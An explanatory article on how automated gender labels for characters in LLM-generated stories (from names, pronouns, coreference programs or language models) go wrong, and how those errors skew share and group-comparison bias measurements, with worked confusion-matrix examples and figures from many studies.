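# Automated gender labels on generated text: how they go wrong and how their errors distort bias measurements

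## What is an automated gender label, and which bias measurements depend on it?

An automated gender label is a category, usually female or male and sometimes non-binary or unknown, that software assigns to a character in a text. Researchers rely on these labels to study gender bias in large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which write text in reply to a request, or prompt. A typical study collects thousands of generated stories or biographies, far more than anyone wants to code by hand, so a second program, the labeller, records which characters are women and which are men. Some labellers look up a character's first name in a table, some count pronouns, and some are language models that are given the story and a question about the character.

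Labellers make mistakes that affect the published result. These mistakes can make a real difference between women and men look smaller, or show a difference where none exists. A labeller with only two categories also cannot represent anyone who fits neither.

### One study from start to end

The prompt "Write a short story about a manager" doesn't specify the manager's gender, and the language model's story may or may not specify it. Because the model's output is partly random, a single story shows very little. Researchers therefore send the same prompt many times, run the labeller on every story and compute the share of stories with a female manager. They then compare that share with a benchmark, such as the share of women among real managers, and report the difference as the gap.

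Che, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Unmasked?*, followed this design closely. They asked for texts of about 80 words about people in 60 occupations, using three wordings of the prompt and generating 20 texts per prompt for each setting they tested. Another language model labelled each text's protagonist as female, male, they, unclear or multiple. It labelled the manager as female in 21% of the stories that a model named LLaDA generated under its default settings. The researchers compared this figure with an unusual benchmark, LLaDA's own probabilities before it generated any text, which put 66% on a female protagonist. They got the 66% by comparing the probabilities of a list of pronouns, without using a labeller. The 21% depends on the labels, so labelling errors could distort the 45-point gap.

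Researchers don't need an automated gender label when the prompt states the gender. In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues used two prompts for each of 63 occupations: "Generate a persona of a [OCCUPATION]", and the same request with "who is a [woman/man/non-binary person]" added. They had to infer gender from the text only for the shorter prompt. *Once Upon a Bias* (2026), a study of children's stories, also sets the groups in the prompt, by asking for a story for "my daughter" or "my son" and comparing the two sets. Those are groups of listeners, so counting how many heroes of the daughters' stories are girls would still require a labeller.

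Researchers tolerate automated gender labels because a prompt that specifies a character's gender cannot show which gender the model would choose when the prompt leaves it open. In *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) add that people can encounter bias in everyday use without naming any identity. They collected 500,000 texts from five models using open-ended prompts, including one for a story about an American doctor who treats a patient. Specifying the gender can also change the story. When Che and colleagues specified it in the prompt, the proportion of stories that remarked on the protagonist's gender as unusual rose from under 0.5% to about 3%.

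### Shares and group comparisons

In a share measurement, gender is the outcome. For *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models for the opening of a story, "including the full name of the main character, who is a [occupation]". They collected 75 stories for each of 106 occupations, or 7,950 per model. A name tool assigned each main character a gender label based on the name, and the researchers computed the balance of women and men in every occupation. Women made up at least 80% of the main characters in 35 occupations, and men did so in only 5. The only remaining step was to compare the results with labour statistics and with human ratings of how male or female each job seems.

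In a group comparison, researchers sort texts by gender label and then compare the groups on some other measure. For *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) generated 9,600 narratives about workers, using prompts that gave the worker's occupation and education but not their gender. A labeller sorted the narratives into female, male and none, and other software scored each one for sentiment, or how positive or negative its sentences are. For the base model, which has not yet had any of the training that turns a model into an assistant, narratives labelled female scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those labelled male. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.01 to 0.36, so the data are compatible with no difference.

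The same labels were also used to measure the share of female labels. After the last stage of training, the odds of a female label were 3.14 times as high as in the base model.

Mickel and colleagues describe the distinction as one between who is represented and how. In their data, women outnumbered men on average across models and occupations, but the words the models used for women and men still differed in stereotyped ways. The share of women therefore does not show whether models describe women and men differently.

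Label errors affect the two measurements differently, so a labeller can be good enough for one and useless for the other, even within a single study. If a labeller marks ten stories about women as male and ten stories about men as female, the share of stories labelled female is still correct, but the sentiment comparison is distorted because each group's average now includes ten stories from the other group. If a labeller instead returns "unknown" for a random half of the stories about women and for none of those about men, the measured share of women is far too low, but the average sentiment of the stories still labelled female stays about the same.

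### What the label is a label of

The target of the label is textual gender, which is the gender that a text gives a character, as careful readers would judge it. The label relies on the text because an invented manager cannot report their own gender as a living person can, and there is nothing about the manager to discover outside the text.

*Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* (Cao and Daumé III, 2021) distinguishes several ways an English text can give a character a gender. Referential gender comes from expressions that refer to a particular person, such as "she". Lexical gender is part of a word's meaning, as with "mother" or "Mrs.". Social gender comes from readers' expectations. Many people who read "My cousin is a librarian" picture a woman, although nothing in the sentence specifies the cousin's gender. The paper also warns against treating a pronoun as equivalent to a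 gender, since the same person may go by "she" in one setting and "he" in another.

BookNLP, a software package for analysing novels, takes a similar approach. Its documentation describes the output as referential gender, distinct from gender identity, and the program labels characters with their pronouns instead of M or F. It can use first names as a hint, but context must be able to override them. The documentation gives the example of the book *Tom and Some Other Girls*, in which Tom's pronoun is "she".

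Social gender is the kind that causes problems in a bias study. If a labeller labels a character "male" because the character is a manager, it adds the stereotype to the data used to measure it.

Three short texts show how far careful readers can get:

- "The manager unlocked the shop before dawn. She had promised her staff that the heating would work."
- "Robin Hale, the manager, unlocked the shop before dawn. The heating had failed again, and the staff would arrive at eight."
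- "Alex Moreno, a non-binary manager, unlocked the shop before dawn. They had promised their staff that the heating would work."

Almost everyone would label the manager referred to as "she" female. Robin Hale has no single right label, because both women and men have that name and a reader who takes Robin for a man is guessing. "Unknown" is probably the best label, if the scheme includes it. Alex Moreno's gender is plain from the text, but a labeller that can only answer female or male would be wrong either way. Without the word "non-binary", Alex's gender would be uncertain too, because English speakers use "they" both for a non-binary person and for a particular person whose gender they do not know.

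Published fiction also has characters like Robin Hale, whose gender is never stated. Cao and Daumé III cite the chef in Daphne du Maurier's novel *Rebecca*. Translators working in languages with grammatical gender had to choose a gender for the chef, and their choices differed.

Characters without a gendered pronoun can be the majority in generated text. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) had six models complete 23,800 stories about talking animals. Averaged over the models, 57.2% of the stories gave the animal a neutral pronoun or no pronoun. For example, one pig was called "it" and another was called only "the pig". A labeller limited to male and female would have assigned an unsupported gender to the animal in more than half of the stories.

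Stories about people leave less room for dispute, though some remains. Two researchers working with Che and colleagues independently labelled the same 300 stories and agreed on the protagonist's gender in 94% of them (a kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). A third researcher decided the other 18. One hundred of the 300 stories came from a pool on which the automatic methods had disagreed, so readers probably disagree less often about ordinary stories. The final data gave each story a single label and didn't show which labels had been disputed.

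### Counting the errors

Researchers measure how often a labeller errs by comparing its labels with reference labels, which they treat as correct. Reference labels come from human annotators or from the gender stated in the prompt. The results go into a confusion matrix, a table that counts how many cases in each reference category received each label from the labeller.

Suppose a model has written 1,000 stories about managers, 200 about women and 800 about men, and the text always makes the manager's gender clear. The labeller gets 90% of each group right.

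| Textual gender | Female label | Male label | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Woman | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Man | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

Two of the standard measures are each calculated within a single row, among characters of the same true gender. Sensitivity is the proportion of female characters who receive a female label, here 180 of 200, or 0.9. Specificity is the proportion of male characters who receive a male label, here 720 of 800, also 0.9.

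Predictive value is calculated down the columns, as the share of characters with a given label who truly belong to that category. It is 720 of 740, or 97%, for the male label and 180 of 260, or 69%, for the female label.

The labeller is right about 900 of the 1,000 stories, so a paper could fairly report 90% accuracy. But 80 of the 260 stories labelled female, almost a third, are about men, and any measurement of sentiment in "stories about women" would include them. This happens because the groups differ in size. The labeller gets one tenth of each group wrong, which adds 80 of the 800 stories about men to the female group but moves only 20 of the 200 stories about women to the male group.

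With p for the true share of women, the general formula is:

predictive value of a female label = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

For the managers this is 0.18 / 0.26, or 69%. If half of the characters were women, the same labeller would reach 90%. If only one in twenty were, it would fall to 32%, and most of the characters labelled as women would be men. Studies of occupational bias cover this kind of range, so a labeller with the same sensitivity and specificity throughout can produce a female group that is almost all women for nurses and mostly men for carpenters.

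The labels on the animal stories had high overall accuracy, but the feminine label was weak. Finkley and colleagues used a program that works out which pronouns refer to which character, and checked its labels by hand on 200 stories, 50 per category. Overall accuracy was 0.95. Every masculine label was right, but only 80% of the feminine ones were. The program missed none of the masculine animals, so the wrong feminine labels must have fallen on animals that the text had left without a gender. In the full collection, 513 stories had a feminine label. If a fifth of those labels were wrong too, about 100 stories were wrongly counted as having a female animal, and the study's conclusion that female animals are nearly absent would, if anything, understate how rare they are.

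The table of 1,000 stories assumes that every story receives a label, but many labellers leave some texts blank. Coverage is the proportion of texts that receive a usable label. Gadhia and colleagues tested their labeller on 9,600 narratives for which the prompt had stated the gender. The label matched the stated gender in 90.5% of them, was the other gender in 5.5%, and was "none" in 4.0%, so coverage was 96.0%. The labeller's accuracy was 90.5% if "none" counts as a mistake, and about 94% if those narratives are left out. Some of the "none" labels may not be mistakes, because in 15.9% of the narratives the character spoke in the first person and no gendered pronoun appeared. A careful reader might also have answered "none" for some of those.

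## How often is gender inferred from a name wrong?

Current name tools are wrong about 3% of the time when they label the names of mostly Western academics. The most popular tool is wrong 43% of the time on the names of Chinese women written in Latin letters. Nearly all of this evidence comes from real people. Language models don't name characters the way parents name children, so both error rates need to be checked on generated stories before being applied to them.

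Researchers who label gender in stories still find names appealing. Chen and colleagues preferred them to pronouns because it is hard to confirm that "she" refers to the protagonist when a story has several characters. First-person narrators also refer to themselves as "I", which doesn't indicate gender.

### From a register to a label

Most name tools start from a register, a table of how many women and how many men have each first name. The tool looks up the name, works out what share of people with that name are women, and compares that share with a threshold, usually 50%. Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, give the example of a register in which 77% of people called Leslie are women, so the tool labels every Leslie female. A name that isn't in the register gets no label.

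The error rate depends heavily on which name records a tool uses. The gender package for the programming language R uses US Social Security records, while the online service Genderize.io pools name frequencies from many countries. Andrea is usually a woman's name in the United States and a man's name in Italy, so a tool that doesn't account for country will mislabel many people named Andrea, whichever gender it assigns to the name.

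Researchers also choose how much doubt about a name's gender to tolerate. Chen and colleagues used a tool called nomquamgender and left out a name only if its score fell between 0.49 and 0.51, almost exactly even. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of ChatGPT as a hiring manager, built a list of gender-neutral names from US baby names. It dropped a name only if the female and male percentages differed by more than 50 points. A name that parents give to girls 74% of the time would count as gender-neutral in the hiring study but as female under Chen and colleagues' rule.

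Some tools use a curated list in which people have recorded how each name is used. The program gender-guesser uses such a list and returns one of six labels: female, mostly female, androgynous, mostly male, male or unknown. Wang, Cervantez and colleagues (2026), in *The Legibility Gap*, used it to label authors cited in scientific papers. The "mostly" labels show some of the uncertainty, but a researcher who needs two groups still has to decide where to put those names.

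Another option is to ask a language model, which relies on associations learned in training rather than a table that can be inspected. *Characterizing Bias* (2025), a benchmark on Simplified and Traditional Chinese, used GPT-4o-mini to label each name on a list as more common for men or for women in Mainland China. A student from Mainland China checked the labels and found no errors.

The wording of the question can greatly change how many names a model labels and how accurately it labels them. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) tested four wordings on 200 Chinese names in Pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin in Latin letters. Given a plain request that allowed the answer "Unknown", Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, labelled only 8% of the names and got about 94% of those right. When asked which gender each name is more commonly associated with, the same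 model labelled every name and got about 55% right, little better than chance.

Language models do not clearly beat the older tools. *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026) compared labels for 440 user names with people's guesses. Labels from the name tool genderComputer matched the guesses for 84% of the names, compared with 88% for the language model LLaMA-3-8B and 80% for Mistral-7B. The guesses were sometimes wrong too. The researchers re-examined 18 names for which people had rejected the tool's female label and found that the tool was right about 9.

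### The ceiling that shared names impose

A tool that labels every Leslie female is wrong about 23% of them. More data about Leslies cannot help, because the tool sees the same six letters each time. The best it can do is pick the majority gender for every name. If f is the share of a name's bearers who are women, the highest accuracy that any name-only labeller can expect on a sample is:

ceiling = average of the larger of f and 1 − f

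In a sample split equally between people named Leslie and people with a name that men hold 98% of the time, the ceiling on accuracy is 87.5%, the average of 77% for Leslie and 98% for the other name.

When men and women share a name, the tool mislabels only people of the less common gender for that name. In a group of 100 Leslies, 77 of them women, it labels all 100 as women. Lockhart and colleagues suggest that researchers who want only a total should add up the probabilities, so that each Leslie counts as 0.77 of a woman. This gives the right total if the proportion of women among Leslies is the same in the register and the sample, but it doesn't identify which Leslies are men.

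The name register often doesn't match the people being labeled. Lockhart and colleagues point out that women make up 56% of the American Sociological Association but 83% of its section on sex and gender. A register built from the whole association would probably undercount women in that section and overcount them in mathematical sociology, where they are 33%. Stories about occupations have the same problem. A Leslie in a story about a nurse may be more likely to be a woman than a Leslie in a story about a carpenter, but the tool gives both the same label.

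### Scholars who reported their own gender

Lockhart and colleagues compared the labels from four name-based gender tools with people's own answers. They emailed people who had published articles in sociology, economics and communication journals, and 19,924 of them, 14% of those contacted, filled in a survey about themselves. The researchers then ran the tools on the respondents' published names. The package named "gender" had the lowest overall error rate, 4.4%. Genderize.io, the most popular of the four, had an error rate of 4.6%, and the more detailed results below are for that tool.

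The tool mislabelled women 3.5 times as often as men, or roughly 7% of women and 2% of men. Among Chinese respondents, it mislabelled 43% of women and 13% of men. It mislabelled all 139 non-binary respondents because its only labels are female and male. They made up less than 1% of the sample but, by a rough calculation from the published figures, about a sixth of the errors. The tool overcounts men and undercounts women because its mistakes about the two groups don't cancel out.

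The 4.6% covers only people who received a label, because the researchers left out everyone for whom the tool returned "unknown". Large differences between groups remained when they repeated the analysis with a stricter threshold, accepting a label only at 99% confidence.

Much of the difficulty in inferring gender from Chinese names comes from spelling them in the Latin alphabet. Lockhart and colleagues give the example of 张伟, a masculine name, and 张薇, a feminine one, which English-language databases both write as "Zhang, Wei". Likewise, a reader of an English story about an engineer called Zhang Wei can't tell the engineer's gender unless something else in the text indicates it.

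Even people who know the culture a name comes from may not be able to infer gender from its English spelling. Wang and colleagues asked participants in China, South Korea, Italy and Germany to pick scholars for a publicity campaign, and told some of them what share of their picks were women. This feedback raised the proportion whose next pick was a Western woman from 7.8% to 21.4%. It had no clear effect on picks of Eastern women, even among the Chinese and South Korean participants. The researchers conclude that once the Eastern names were spelled in English, nobody could tell from them that a scholar was a woman.

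### Two samples, two very different pictures

Pipal and colleagues ran the same five labellers on a hard sample and an easy one. The hard sample was 10,000 given names in Pinyin, drawn from a dataset that records the gender of about 30 million shareholders of Chinese companies. They took equal numbers of names from four bands, based on the percentage of a name's bearers who were women: over 80%, 50% to 80%, 20% to 50%, and under 20%. The easy sample was 300 authors cited in political science journals. A research assistant had recorded each author's gender from public profiles, without seeing any tool's label.

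The Chinese data show the proportion of women and men with each name, but not the gender of any one person. Pipal and colleagues therefore scored the labels in two ways. Majority agreement is the share of labelled names for which the tool returned the name's more common gender, and a perfect tool could reach 100%. Individual accuracy is the chance that the label is right for a randomly chosen person with the name. For the 10,000 names, it can reach at most 79.7%, because women and men share some of them.

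| Labeller | Chinese names: coverage | Chinese names: majority agreement | Chinese names: individual accuracy | Political scientists: accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genderize.io | 79.3% | 70.4% | 64.8% | 97.4% |
| gender package | 3.8% | 56.5% | 55.7% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.4% | 87.7% | 78.7% | 98.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.2% | 85.1% | 78.9% | 97.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.6% | 81.7% | 75.3% | 97.9% |

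The language models look better than Genderize.io on the Chinese names partly because they answered "Unknown" for most of them. On the 735 names that both Haiku and Genderize.io labelled, each agreed with the majority gender 85.4% of the time. Gemini was still more accurate than Genderize.io on the 2,308 names that both labelled, at 87.7% against 80.9%.

Because of this caution, Haiku labelled only 10.4% of majority-female names as female, against 61.6% for Genderize.io. When Haiku did label a name female, the name was majority-female 91.7% of the time, against 69.2% for Genderize.io, but a study that used Haiku's labels would lose nearly all of its women. In a separate test on race labels for voters, Haiku's missing labels also distorted a measured difference in age.

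The gap between the two samples has several causes, and the mix of names is a large one. For half of the Chinese names, the more common gender makes up 80% or less of the people with that name, because the researchers wanted ambiguous names. On names where that share was between 50% and 60%, every tool's individual accuracy was about 51% or 52%, and a tool that always chose the more common gender would reach only 55.5%. On names where the share was above 80%, Gemini's majority agreement rose to 95.7%, close to its score on the political scientists.

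Genderize.io reached only 80.5% on those clear names, so ambiguity does not explain all of its errors. Its register has too little information about Chinese names. Setting its country option to China raised its overall agreement from 70.4% to 73.7% but reduced its coverage from 79.3% to 50.0%.

The results also depend on whether one counts names or people. The figures in the table give a rare name the same weight as a common one. When names are weighted by their number of bearers, Gemini's majority agreement on the labelled names rises from 87.7% to 97.6%, and that of Genderize.io from 70.4% to 84.2%, because common names tend to be less ambiguous. The sample of political scientists already counts people.

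The political scientists' scores also leave out hard cases, because they cover only authors whom both the tool and the research assistant could classify. That was 229 of the 300 authors for Genderize.io and 270 for Haiku. A second person coded a subset of the authors and agreed with the research assistant on the gender of 97.1% of them. Because the human coders disagreed that often, scores between 97.0% and 98.1% are too close to show which tools are more accurate.

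Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 2.5 7B are small or older models, and a stronger model may well recognise more Chinese names. It still could not exceed the 79.7% ceiling, which depends only on how each name is split between women and men.

Error rates can change sharply even between samples of researchers. *Do more heads imply better performance?* (2026), a study of scientific teams, used the commercial tool NamSor because an earlier comparison had found that it misclassified about 2% of cases. When the researchers checked it on 384 authors in their own data whose gender was already on record, it was right about 337 of them (87.76%). Its error rate was therefore about 12%, roughly six times the earlier figure.

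### Names that models made up

Kalhor and Bahrak (2025), in *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs*, tested tools that infer gender from names on names generated by four language models. They asked each model to suggest a name for a hypothetical person, giving only a field of study, a profession, a favourite colour or a sport. For example, one prompt asked for a name for a story character who likes green. They repeated each of 96 prompts 100 times in Persian and in English. Persian has no gendered pronouns, so a name is often the clearest sign of gender in a short Persian text.

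Two tools, Genderize.io and NamSor, labelled every name. They disagreed on 13.16% of the Persian names and 3.48% of the English ones. Most of the disputed Persian names were rare, archaic or newly coined, and the researchers settled them by looking up the conventional gender in Iran's official name repository. They also checked 200 randomly chosen names by hand. Genderize.io had labelled 95% of the Persian names correctly and NamSor 86%. For English names, the figures were 98% and 97.5%.

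Comparing two tools catches only the errors on which they differ. Kalhor and Bahrak report an accuracy of 76% for Genderize.io and 24% for NamSor, apparently on just the names where the two disagreed. If so, Genderize.io's mistakes on those names amount to about 3% of all the Persian names. The hand check put its total error rate at 5%, so both tools gave the same wrong label on perhaps 2% of the names, and the repository was never consulted for these. The hand check covered only 200 names, so the true share could easily be smaller or larger.

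The English results are close to those for the political scientists, which suggests that ordinary names are no harder to label when a model generates them. A label counted as right if it matched the name's conventional gender. The prompts were only for a name, so there was no story that could contradict that gender. The check therefore corresponds to Pipal and colleagues' majority agreement and does not measure how often a name label matches the gender of a character in a full text.

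In full stories written by models, a few names recur far more often than names do in any population. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models with prompts as simple as "Write a story." The name Elias appeared in 26.5% of them, Mara in 16.7% and Elara in 13.1%. Elias was about 900 times as frequent as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels, and Elara hardly occurs in those novels.

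Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, found the same pattern in 44,782 stories by 20 models. Under ordinary prompts, a model gave its most frequent name to more than a fifth of its named characters on average. The tool's label for that one name therefore determines about a fifth of the labels. If that label is wrong, an error rate measured over thousands of different names would not show this. But such data are quick to check, because a researcher can cover a large part of the collection by reading a few stories for each of the most common names.

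Many of the characters' first names are missing from registers. Mozo Quesada and colleagues looked them up in official records for each language. In the English stories, only 52.2% of named characters had a name that appears in US Social Security data for 1880 to 2008. The share was 65.0% for Spanish, 75.7% for French and 42.7% for German, but the languages are not comparable because the German register covered only a single year of Berlin births. A tool that relied on the US records would leave almost half of the named English characters without a label, though a broader register such as Genderize.io's would probably cover more.

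Prompts that ask for variety can make this much worse. When the researchers banned each model's 20 most frequent names, the share of English characters with a registered name fell to 20.2%. Under the ban, Llama 3.3 70B named 78 characters Zorvath.

Other characters have no name. Of the 88,919 characters that Mozo Quesada and colleagues extracted, 27,554, or 31%, were unnamed or identified only by a role, such as "the detective". Chen and colleagues' prompt avoided this problem by requiring a full name.

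A character in a model's story may not have the gender usually associated with their name. *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) reports a small test in which ChatGPT wrote 40 texts about a woman, 40 about a man and 40 about a non-binary person. Alex was the most common name for both the men (6) and the non-binary characters (11), so a tool that labelled every Alex male would have been wrong about those 11. Another ten non-binary characters were called Taylor, which the hiring study lists as a female name. The test shows that the share of women among real people called Alex or Taylor doesn't reliably predict the gender of ChatGPT's characters. Since the prompts fixed the gender in equal numbers, we can't tell from it how often a model would write a non-binary Alex unprompted.

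The women in the same test had names such as Emma, Sarah and Emily, which a name tool should label easily. Error rates on generated text could therefore be lower than in the surveys of scholars when a model uses mostly conventional names, and much higher when it uses mostly neutral or invented ones. The error rate depends on the share of women among characters with a given name in the texts under study, which a register of births does not record.

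### Whether a name can stand for a gender

Some researchers object to inferring gender from names, however low the error rate. In *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024), Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues argue that nobody can know how often a name tool is wrong about a group of people without asking them. An error rate measured in one group may not hold for another, so a survey of social scientists publishing in English is weak evidence about, for example, the users of a website in India. Gautam and colleagues conclude that name-based results should not be taken seriously without self-reported data from the same setting.

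They also see no safe way to handle a name that both women and men use. If a tool rates the name Miaoran 60% female and the researcher labels every Miaoran female, every error mislabels someone as female. If the researcher drops every Miaoran instead, the sample loses more people from some groups than from others.

Their deeper objection is that researchers who infer identity from names are measuring the wrong thing, even when most of their labels happen to be right. A person's identity, how they present themselves and how others perceive them can all differ, and a name is at best evidence about some of these.

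Kalhor and Bahrak reply that they use a name as a stand-in for the stereotypes a model associates with an occupation or a colour, not to study anyone's identity. Lockhart and colleagues allow for such uses. They recommend name tools for studying how others categorise people, such as whether reviewers treat authors with East Asian names differently, but advise against them for studying identity. Gautam and colleagues also accept part of this. They consider it fine to show that a model links the name Marius with "he", and "marginally acceptable" to draw conclusions about gender bias from the names of imaginary people. They still worry that the practice reinforces the belief that names reveal gender.

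The objection that error rates are unknown is much weaker for generated stories, because a researcher can read the story and check whether the label fits the text. Names shared by men and women are still just as serious a problem. If a character is called Miaoran, a method that relies on the name must either guess the same gender every time or leave the character unlabeled.

The reply about associations holds only for a limited kind of claim. A name label can support the claim that a model gives plumbers names that people associate with men. The stronger claim, that a model writes plumbers as men, needs evidence from the text, where a pronoun can show that the label is wrong. Kalhor and Bahrak move towards the stronger claim when they compare the male names that models suggest for engineering with the share of engineering and science graduates in Iran who are women, about 70%. That comparison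 treats the names as if they were actual men and women.

Even the weaker claim needs more evidence than a register, which counts the people who have a name but doesn't measure what readers associate with it. If 77% of Leslies are women, it doesn't follow that 77% of readers picture a woman when they read about a Leslie, and readers in Italy and the United States will picture different people when they read about an Andrea. There may be no people named Elara or Zorvath to count, though readers may still form an impression from the sound. Asking a sample of readers what gender they associate with each name would measure the association directly. The list would be short, because models reuse the same few names so often.

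## What goes wrong when gender is read from pronouns?

A pronoun is usually better evidence of a character's gender than a name. If a story about Robin Hale calls Robin "she", readers no longer have to guess. But the common pronoun rules don't check whom a pronoun refers to. In the stories that Che and colleagues examined most closely, most of the pronoun rule's errors occurred where other characters' pronouns also appeared. Some characters have no gendered pronoun, or have one that doesn't settle their gender.

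### Three rules and a short story

Researchers use three main kinds of rule:

- Majority: count the female words in the text (she, her, hers, herself) and the male words (he, him, his, himself). The larger count decides the label. If both counts are zero, the label is "neutral".
- First pronoun: read from the beginning and stop at the first pronoun, which decides the label. If there is no pronoun, there is no label.
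- Weighted words: score every word from −1 (strongly male) to 1 (strongly female) and combine the scores into one number. The label is female above an upper threshold, male below a lower one, and neutral in between.

Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *BOLD*, a benchmark for bias in generated text, used a majority rule and two weighted ones. Their majority rule also counted a few nouns, such as "woman" and "boys". For the weighted rules they used word vectors, lists of numbers that represent words by the contexts in which they occur. A word's score, b, measures how closely its vector points in the direction from "he" to "she". One weighted rule takes the score of the most strongly gendered word in the text. The other combines all the words:

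text score = sum of (sign of b × b²) / sum of |b|

The thresholds are −0.25 and 0.25. Squaring the scores keeps the many neutral words from outweighing the few gendered ones. If one word in a ten-word text scores 0.6 and the other nine score 0.05, the plain average is about 0.11, which would make the text neutral, but the weighted score is 0.36, which makes it female.

Here is an invented reply to a request for a story about an engineer:

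> The engineer was inspecting the bridge when a driver waved to her. He had lost his dog, and he thought it was under the arch. She climbed down and found it asleep. He carried it back to his van.

| Rule | What the rule finds | Label for the engineer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority | Five male pronouns, two female | Male |
| First pronoun | "her" | Female |

The first-pronoun rule correctly labels the engineer as a woman, but only because of the word order. If the story opened with "A driver waved his hat at the engineer on the bridge", the first pronoun would be "his" and both rules would label her male. A weighted rule has the same weakness, because it also pools the words about the engineer with those about the driver.

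### Other people's pronouns, and characters without any

This error can happen more often in stories with more people. The story openings that Chen and colleagues collected averaged 1,388 words, long enough to include several coworkers and relatives. The direction of the error depends on the gender of those minor characters. If most of them are men, a majority rule will mislabel more women as men than men as women, and the measured share of women will be too low.

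The text models generate may sometimes hide the problem. Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Agree to Disagree?*, a study of whether models use the right pronouns for people, that models tended to give everyone in a scene the same pronouns. For example, a doctor called "she" would talk to a patient called "she". The researchers didn't count how often this happened.

Pronoun rules do worse on first-person stories, because "I" doesn't indicate gender. If an engineer narrates the story and refers to a boss as "he", both rules label the engineer male. If the narrator mentions nobody else, the rules return no gender, which does less harm.

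Asking a model to rewrite the story in the third person doesn't solve this. *ProText* (Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite 640 short texts written by 100 English speakers. In one text, the narrator had strayed onto national park land while hunting. GPT-4o wrote that the hunter "found himself" in a confrontation with a warden, although nothing in the original except the hunting hinted at the narrator's gender. A pronoun rule applied to the new version would record the model's stereotype as the narrator's gender.

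Some third-person stories avoid pronouns by repeating the character's name or role. In the animal stories that Finkley and colleagues collected, this happened 19% of the time on average, but 46.6% of the time for the model OLMo3. Pronoun rules therefore label a much smaller share of some models' stories than of others'. Within one model, the missing labels can also fall mostly on one group. Subramonian and colleagues found that Llama-70B often avoided pronouns for people whose stated pronoun was "xe", but used the other pronouns correctly. A researcher who drops the unlabelled texts would then lose a larger share of the texts about these people than of those about others.

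### "They", "xe" and pronouns that change

"They" can refer to one person or to several. If the bridge story ended with "They walked back to the road together", a rule that treats "they" as a sign of a non-binary character would count it as evidence that the engineer is non-binary. "They" and "them" can also refer to things. In one text that Subramonian and colleagues checked, a dietitian explained that people are better at writing things down than at remembering them, and the first-pronoun rule treated "them" as the dietitian's pronoun. A rule that ignores "they" avoids these mistakes but can't label a character like Alex Moreno, the non-binary manager whose only pronoun is "they".

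Language models have also had trouble with singular "they". *Gender-Inclusive Grammatical Error Correction through Augmentation* (2023) suggests that this is partly because singular "they" is much rarer than plural "they". In the rewriting test by Kotek and colleagues, a model turned a neighbour called Mr. Jackson, whom the text referred to as "they", into a family of Jacksons.

The word lists in *BOLD* don't contain neopronouns, which are newer pronouns, such as "xe", that some non-binary people use. When a character's only pronoun is "xe", a rule with such lists either finds nothing or picks up the pronoun of someone else in the story. Adding "xe" to the list isn't enough, because its other forms vary. Of two datasets that Subramonian and colleagues used, one has "xem" as the form that corresponds to "him" and the other has "xir". The models also wrote forms in the wrong grammatical case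 and sometimes switched to other neopronouns, such as "ze".

A character's pronoun may also change partway through. In one continuation of a text about Dennis, whose stated pronoun was "xe", the model began with "Xe" and later wrote "He was strong and a fighter". The first-pronoun rule misses this change because it stops at "Xe". Here the change is the model's error, but a change can also be part of the story. Cao and Daumé III collected 95 documents that include people whose names or pronouns change during an article. A careful reader can usually tell an error from a transition, but the first-pronoun rule reports the earlier pronoun and the majority rule reports the more frequent one, whatever the reason for the change.

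### Linking each pronoun to a character

Coreference resolution is the task of working out which expressions in a text refer to the same person or thing. A program first finds the expressions and then sorts them into clusters. For the bridge story, it should produce three:

- the engineer, her, She
- a driver, He, his, he, He, his
- his dog, it, it, it

The labeller then looks only at the engineer's cluster and returns "female". The program can overlook a pronoun, put it in the wrong cluster, or split one character into two clusters, with "the engineer" in one and "She" in the other.

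Programs overlook some pronouns far more often than others. Cao and Daumé III tested several programs on their 95 documents, in which 18% of the pronouns were neopronouns. Every program found at least 95% of the forms of "he" and "she". On average, the programs found about 90% of the forms of "they" but only about 13% of the neopronouns, and two programs found no neopronouns at all. These figures count a pronoun as found even if the program linked it to the wrong person.

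Older programs also handled "he" better than "she". *Ellipsis Resolution as Question Answering* (2019) reports that a program matched "he" and "his" to the right expression 20% more often than "she" and "her". The likely reason, according to the paper, is that female pronouns were half as common in the collection of texts. If the same difference appeared in generated stories, female characters would go unlabeled more often than male ones.

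For a study of occupations, links based on stereotypes are the biggest danger. In "The engineer told the nurse that she would repair the pump herself", the woman is the engineer. A program that tends to link "she" to nurses would give the pronoun to the wrong character, and the study would undercount female engineers. An earlier test set of paired sentences, Winogender Schemas, revealed this fault, according to *WinoPron* (2024), which corrects several flaws in the set. On the improved sentences, programs trained specifically for coreference did very poorly with singular "they" and "xe", while some sizes of FLAN-T5, a general language model, handled them well. Since the weakness varies by program, a researcher can test for it before choosing one.

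Even a program that works well overall needs its labels checked where the errors occur. Finkley and colleagues reviewed by hand the animal stories that their program, FastCoref, had labelled as neutral or without a pronoun. But the wrong labels in their sample were all feminine, and the paper doesn't mention a similar review of the stories labelled feminine.

### A human check of the first-pronoun rule

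Subramonian and colleagues used the first-pronoun rule instead of coreference programs because these programs often fail to recognise neopronouns and certain names. They checked the rule against people's judgments.

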